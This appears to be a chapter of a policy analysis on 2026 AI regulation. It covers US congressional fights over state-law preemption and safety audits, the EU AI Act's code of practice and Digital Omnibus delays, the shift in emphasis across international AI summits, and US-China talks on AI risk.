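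In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, but would let states keep their general laws protecting children and consumers. The plan combined two separate aims. One was a single national standard, which would address companies' complaints about conflicting rules even if it were strict. The other was to keep the burden minimal, which would reduce companies' duties even if each state adopted the same light rules separately.

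### Audits in exchange for preemption

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the first serious attempt at a trade on 4 June 2026, when they released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would stop states from regulating how developers build AI models for three years, but would still let them regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would accept federal duties, including publishing safety plans and reporting incidents on the same schedule as in SB 53.

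Some of these duties were stricter than California's. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that licensed auditors would check each large developer every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. The draft set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that ignored one duty for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53 if the lapse counted as a single violation. The audits and the limits on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

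*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, objected to its preemption of state laws, as did groups that liked parts of its safety plan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but said this did not justify stopping states from writing their own safeguards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling".

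These critics objected that the draft would take away the states' power to do more and give too little federal protection in return. Their dispute is about who decides, and it would remain even if every duty in the draft cost developers nothing. The cost to companies also matters, because states can use their power to impose expensive rules, but trade group estimates such as CCIA's $600 billion do not measure that cost reliably.

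Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. They put its safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The act would require developers of frontier models to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI.

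### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that replaces this ban with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people more. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

Suppose, for example, that federal law requires an incident report within 15 days, one state requires it within 72 hours, and another allows 30 days. Under a federal ceiling, the deadline would be 15 days everywhere. Under a federal floor, it would be 72 hours in the first state and 15 days in the others. A developer that sells one model nationwide would then probably prepare every report within 72 hours, so in practice it would still follow a single rule, set by the strictest state.

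The arrangement gets more complicated if one state has the shortest deadline and another demands the most detailed report. Someone would also have to decide whether a fast, brief report protects people more than a slow, thorough one. A federal floor therefore does not guarantee the uniform rules that companies want. A federal ceiling would guarantee them, but Congress might be slow to raise it when a new danger appeared. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia objected to the three-year limit on states because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

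Despite the slogans, both sides in that debate could accept a single strong standard in principle. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, said that preemption was not an objective in itself and that he wanted consistent rules in all 50 states. He also wanted to avoid unnecessary barriers to development. Butler said that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them in a national law, which could then provide a common standard. The two would probably disagree about which barriers are necessary.

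Fiefia proposed another division, leaving catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. The state governors took a similar position on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. They want Washington to oversee national and international risks, and states to govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee. This resembles the June draft, which would have removed states' power over AI development but kept their power over its use. It remains unclear what states may do if federal protection turns out to be weak or late.

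### What the two sides accept

By 2026 there was broad agreement on published safety plans and incident reports. They appear in SB 53, in HB 286 and in both federal proposals, which Democrats and Republicans sponsored. Outside audits have also gained support since California legislators left them out of SB 53. In September Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

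Agreement on the word "audit" still leaves much to negotiate. Schruers wants lawmakers to first define what an auditor would measure and against what standard. Fiefia is concerned about conflicts of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether auditors could hold back a release.

The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for a version of the safety audits that nearly everyone accepts, but it is voluntary and does not limit how fast developers advance. A company that broke it would not face the daily penalties in the June draft. The Accord also leaves preemption unsettled, because a voluntary agreement cannot override state law.

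Liability is still contested, and none of these measures includes a general limit on the pace of development. SB 1047 came closest because it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but developers could have kept training more capable ones. Legislators have therefore agreed mostly on measures that do little to limit capability. Their agreement supports the claim that some safeguards are compatible with fast progress, but it does not show whether the two sides could agree on a safeguard that required developers to wait, such as the pacing that Amodei and Altman called for.

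### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the new House, and a Democratic majority of 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Those voters include people angry about electricity bills or noise, so the poll does not show a mandate for any particular safety rule.

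Trahan's outline appeared 16 days after the election. Lau and colleagues report that she might advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. They say the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. With a Democratic majority, she no longer needs a Republican partner to pass a bill in the House. The election may therefore have strengthened her bargaining position, but she faced other pressures too. A safety group had run advertisements against preemption in her home state, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze.

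On the day Trahan published her outline, House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to support AI safety bills and brief Congress after serious incidents. Its co-chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counts 26 other founding members, seven of them Republicans, which brings the total to eight Republicans among 29 members.

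The caucus presented safety and innovation as compatible, as others had before it. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) quotes Moran as saying, "We don't have to choose between innovation and safety." One of SB 1047's sponsors had said nearly the same after the veto in 2024. Members of both parties had also called for guardrails before the election. On 15 September ten House members, including Obernolte and two other Republicans, cited the attack on Hugging Face and asked their leaders to take up AI safety bills immediately. The summer's accidents probably did more than the election to make safety prominent in Congress.

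Whitesides describes the false choice differently from Moran. He says people in Washington too often present the only options as doing nothing or banning AI altogether. This complaint about the range of policies being considered is easier to defend than the claim that safety and innovation never conflict. It is also consistent with the polls in which support for a ban fell sharply once people could choose regulation instead.

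Republican leaders had not adopted the caucus's view. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI development than the people doing the work, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. Trump insisted that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Both were again arguing about who should decide, since Johnson would leave the decisions largely to companies and Trump would make them himself.

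Despite the caucus's shared language, two of its members, Obernolte and Trahan, disagree about whether stronger state laws should survive. The new majorities will not settle the question alone, because most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate and Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach that number. If Trump vetoed a bill that left strong state laws in place, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. None of the three speakers at the December debate predicted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year.

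## Negotiations in the European Union and at the international summits

The European Union (EU) already has the kind of comprehensive AI law that none of those three American speakers expected within a year. Its governments had also argued about whether safety duties would hold back their own companies. At the international summits, leaders negotiated declarations with no legal force, so they bargained mostly over wording. Both sets of negotiations are evidence about firms and countries, but not about whether safety training weakens a model.

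### Three governments against binding rules

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, written before ChatGPT, mainly regulated particular uses of AI. France later proposed extending it to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, but opposed such rules about 18 months afterwards, in late 2023. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation, so that European companies could "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI".

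Kraus traces the French reversal largely to Mistral, a start-up that raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a former French digital minister whom Kraus calls one of its co-founders, had warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. The three governments were therefore defending Europe's position in the industry. American companies could have complied with the rules and kept improving their models, and Europe would still have lost that position.

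The European Parliament insisted on binding rules, and in December 2023 negotiators agreed on two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for severe risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

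That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American frontier laws. Under the cost assumptions used earlier for those laws, reaching it would cost about $14 million. Probably only a handful of models exceeded it in 2023, nearly all of them American. The compromise therefore gave Parliament binding rules for the most capable models and spared Mistral the heaviest duties for a while. As computing gets cheaper, more European companies will cross the threshold.

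The Act also has stronger penalties than California's SB 53. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the large developer in the earlier example, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is more than the cost of delaying a release for a month, so the developer might lose money by breaking the rules to avoid the delay.

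### Who signed the code of practice

The Act left many details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can voluntarily sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way. The code thus brought back a form of self-regulation, now as a way to comply with the law rather than a replacement for it.

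OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, partly because of departures from copyright law and the risk of exposing trade secrets.

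xAI's choice is informative because it separated safety from the other requirements. A headline count of companies that rejected some or all of the code would include xAI, even though it accepted the part on catastrophic risks. But the signatures do not prove that the safety duties were cheap. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and proving compliance without the code might have cost them more.

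Mistral signed in the same month that it and dozens of other European companies asked the EU to delay much of the Act by two years. A year later, the companies got part of what they had asked for.

### What the Omnibus postponed and what it changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. It made changes of several kinds:

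| Subject | Before | After | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 | Date |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 | Date |
| Staff understanding of AI | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it | Lighter duty |
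| AI "safety components" in products | Unclear definition | Functions that only add convenience or efficiency excluded | Narrower scope |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 | New duty |
| AI systems built on a general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office supervises them if one company made both | It also does so if two companies in the same group made them | Stronger supervision |

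SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* lists the new dates for the postponed duties. The duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, were not postponed.

The EU's reason for the delay was that the technical standards for compliance and the national bodies that would check it were both late, which made the burden heavier than expected. In the invented negotiation over testing, the company and the regulator both wanted detailed instructions. The EU had set a deadline before it had written the instructions, and some of the cost that companies complained about came from that rather than from the protection itself.

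The postponement still leaves job applicants whom a faulty system rejects in 2027 without protections that the original timetable promised. Some of this loss could be permanent, because the high-risk duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker significantly changes the design. A company that launches a system in November 2027 instead of January 2028 may therefore avoid the duties for years.

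National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause, which is fair given the new ban and the unchanged duties for general-purpose models. An unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, goes too far in claiming that nothing already in force was rolled back. The EU weakened an existing duty to ensure that staff understand AI, because it burdened smaller companies in particular. That change was substantive, though it may do little harm.

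The new ban applies to the sale of AI systems, not their development. It covers systems intended to produce the forbidden images, as well as systems that can foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards, such as filters or refusal training. The EU states that the ban should not stop developers from building the ability to generate or edit images. An image generator can therefore stay on the market without losing its general capability, although its filter may wrongly block some harmless pictures.

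### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The titles of the four main AI summits moved away from safety, and their declarations followed a similar path:

| Summit | Emphasis of the main declaration | Did the US, UK and China endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 2023 | Serious risks from the most capable models | All three |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion as joint goals | US and UK only |
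| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | China only |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | Wider access and economic benefits, with secure and trustworthy AI | All three |

The Bletchley Declaration named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, and warned of deliberate misuse and of problems in controlling AI. At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below their own limits. These promises were voluntary, but they came closer to a rule about capability than anything in the leaders' declarations.

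In Paris, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". He argued restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", and called for international rules that encourage AI instead of strangling it. He also objected to ideological bias in AI. Kraus explains that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, because the term can cover misinformation and discrimination as well as weapons and loss of control.

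The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, but for different reasons. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. At least part of Britain's objection was therefore that the text did too little about danger, so it is a mistake to read both refusals as votes for innovation over safety.

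The change of emphasis began before Vance. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) noted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, before Trump's election, that France was turning the Safety Summit into an Action Summit and giving innovation more weight. They thought this approach might appeal to more countries, especially developing ones. India's use of "impact" in the title of its February 2026 summit suggests they were right.

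### Safety and adoption in developing countries

Wiaterek and colleagues wrote before the New Delhi summit that developing countries should treat safety and security as conditions for lasting innovation. They fear that pressure to catch up with richer countries will lead the governments with the least money to recover from failures to adopt AI hastily.

Besides M-PESA and the attack on Costa Rica, discussed earlier, they cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. They blame a failure to consider local risks and contrast it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of building safety into training and infrastructure from the start. The example can be read another way, since the government shelved the finished plant in 1986 partly because of safety concerns. The Philippines lost both the money and the electricity. Studying the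 site earlier might have saved the money, but it might also have shown that the country should not build there.

Another of their figures can't be right. They put the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at $4.12 billion, or 10% of GDP, but the continent's combined GDP was roughly $2.7 trillion, so $4.12 billion would be about 0.15% of it.

Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety work speeds adoption by building trust, but they also say that public trust in AI is already high across developing countries. If so, distrust is not the main obstacle to adoption there, and more safety work would do little to speed it up. The American study of hospital networks also suggests that protective rules help most where people are wary. Wiaterek and colleagues would have a stronger case if they argued that safety work helps keep trust after a serious failure, but they would need to show that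 people abandoned a technology after an accident and that precautions prevented this elsewhere.

### The renamed safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The institutes tested advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and worked on standards. Araujo and colleagues list funding of £100 million until 2030 for the British institute and $10 million for 2024/25 for the American one. Neither institute could regulate companies, so renaming them could not remove any of developers' legal duties.

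Soon after the Paris summit, the British institute became the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus points out that this reversed a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The change therefore mattered little to people worried about catastrophe but was a real loss to those worried about unfair treatment by a welfare algorithm.

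Months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and now evaluates Chinese models too. Before either institute changed its name, some critics had complained that such bodies neglected national competitiveness, and others that they neglected fairness and bias. The American government responded by adding competitiveness to its institute's work, while the British government moved further from addressing fairness and bias.

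### Whether changed words meant changed duties

Kraus sees a broad retreat from safety among liberal democracies. His opening example is the statement on AI that the G7 group of rich democracies issued in 2025, which did not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier the same group had produced a detailed code of conduct on testing and security. He shows convincingly that leaders' language changed. What governments required of companies followed the language less closely:

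| Case | Change in words | Change in duties or work |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | "Safety" became "Security" | Work on bias dropped, tests for dangerous capabilities kept |
| American institute | "Safety" removed from the name | New task of resisting foreign rules, risk tests kept |
| G7 statement, 2025 | "Safety" absent | None, since the 2023 code was already voluntary |
| EU liability directive, 2025 | More emphasis on competitiveness | Commission withdrew the proposal |
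| EU duties for general-purpose models | More emphasis on competitiveness | Duties began on time in August 2025 |
| EU high-risk duties | Promise of a high level of protection repeated | Start delayed by 12 or 16 months |

The last two cases are the most useful because they involve binding law, and in both, political language was a poor guide to what happened to the legal duties. The duties most relevant to catastrophic risk took effect on time while European leaders were talking about competitiveness. The EU then postponed other duties while repeatedly promising, in the same regulation, not to reduce protection.

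Kraus wrote in August 2025 that efforts to reduce risk were "increasingly the exception". California enacted SB 53 within two months, and New York and Illinois followed, so legal duties on frontier developers increased after the retreat he described. His account remains accurate for American federal policy, where Congress has not passed a comparable law.

Even where words and duties changed together, the new words may not have caused the change in duties. A British government that wanted good relations with Trump, for example, had a reason both to rename its institute and to drop its work on bias. Framing probably had more influence over which topics counted as "safety". Vance's allies attacked work on bias and misinformation, and the British institute gave up those topics.

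### The United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss the dangers of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of SI and a channel for reporting SI incidents. The Chinese announcement was almost the same, but it used "AI" in place of "Super Intelligence" and "SI".

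Trump claimed that Xi Jinping seemed to like the new term. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Using different labels in this way is close to equivalency framing. It did not prevent agreement, and each government could use the word it preferred at home.

The first exchange took place within trade negotiations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Combining the subjects lets each side offer concessions on tariffs in return for concessions on safety, but a trade dispute could then interrupt the safety talks. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027.

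The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the United States and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. He also said nobody should have illusions about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

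The channel will also depend on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggested that the two countries would be likely to use it if an AI agent broke into computer systems in either one. He said both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no such federal requirement for frontier developers, and the bill that would create one is stalled by the dispute over state laws. Even a good reporting law has limits, since the US government could not have warned China about the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI knew of it.

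Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Trump attacked global regulation. According to China's account, Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account mentions no specific safety mechanism. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

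Competition continued throughout. According to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The new limits on Chinese access to chips came out that week.

These talks refute the strongest version of the fixed-pie assumption, that no agreement that helps a rival is worth signing. Both countries benefit if a warning stops one of them from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. But the two countries have so far agreed only on measures that would not slow either one's AI development. An alert channel reduces capability by almost nothing, although a government might hesitate to use it if the details of an incident revealed what its models could do.

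Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He said America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. A small lead also leaves little room for caution in the race models. A joint slowdown of the kind Amodei wants would be much harder to negotiate than a hotline, because each government would need proof that the other had slowed down.

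The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced any results from it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
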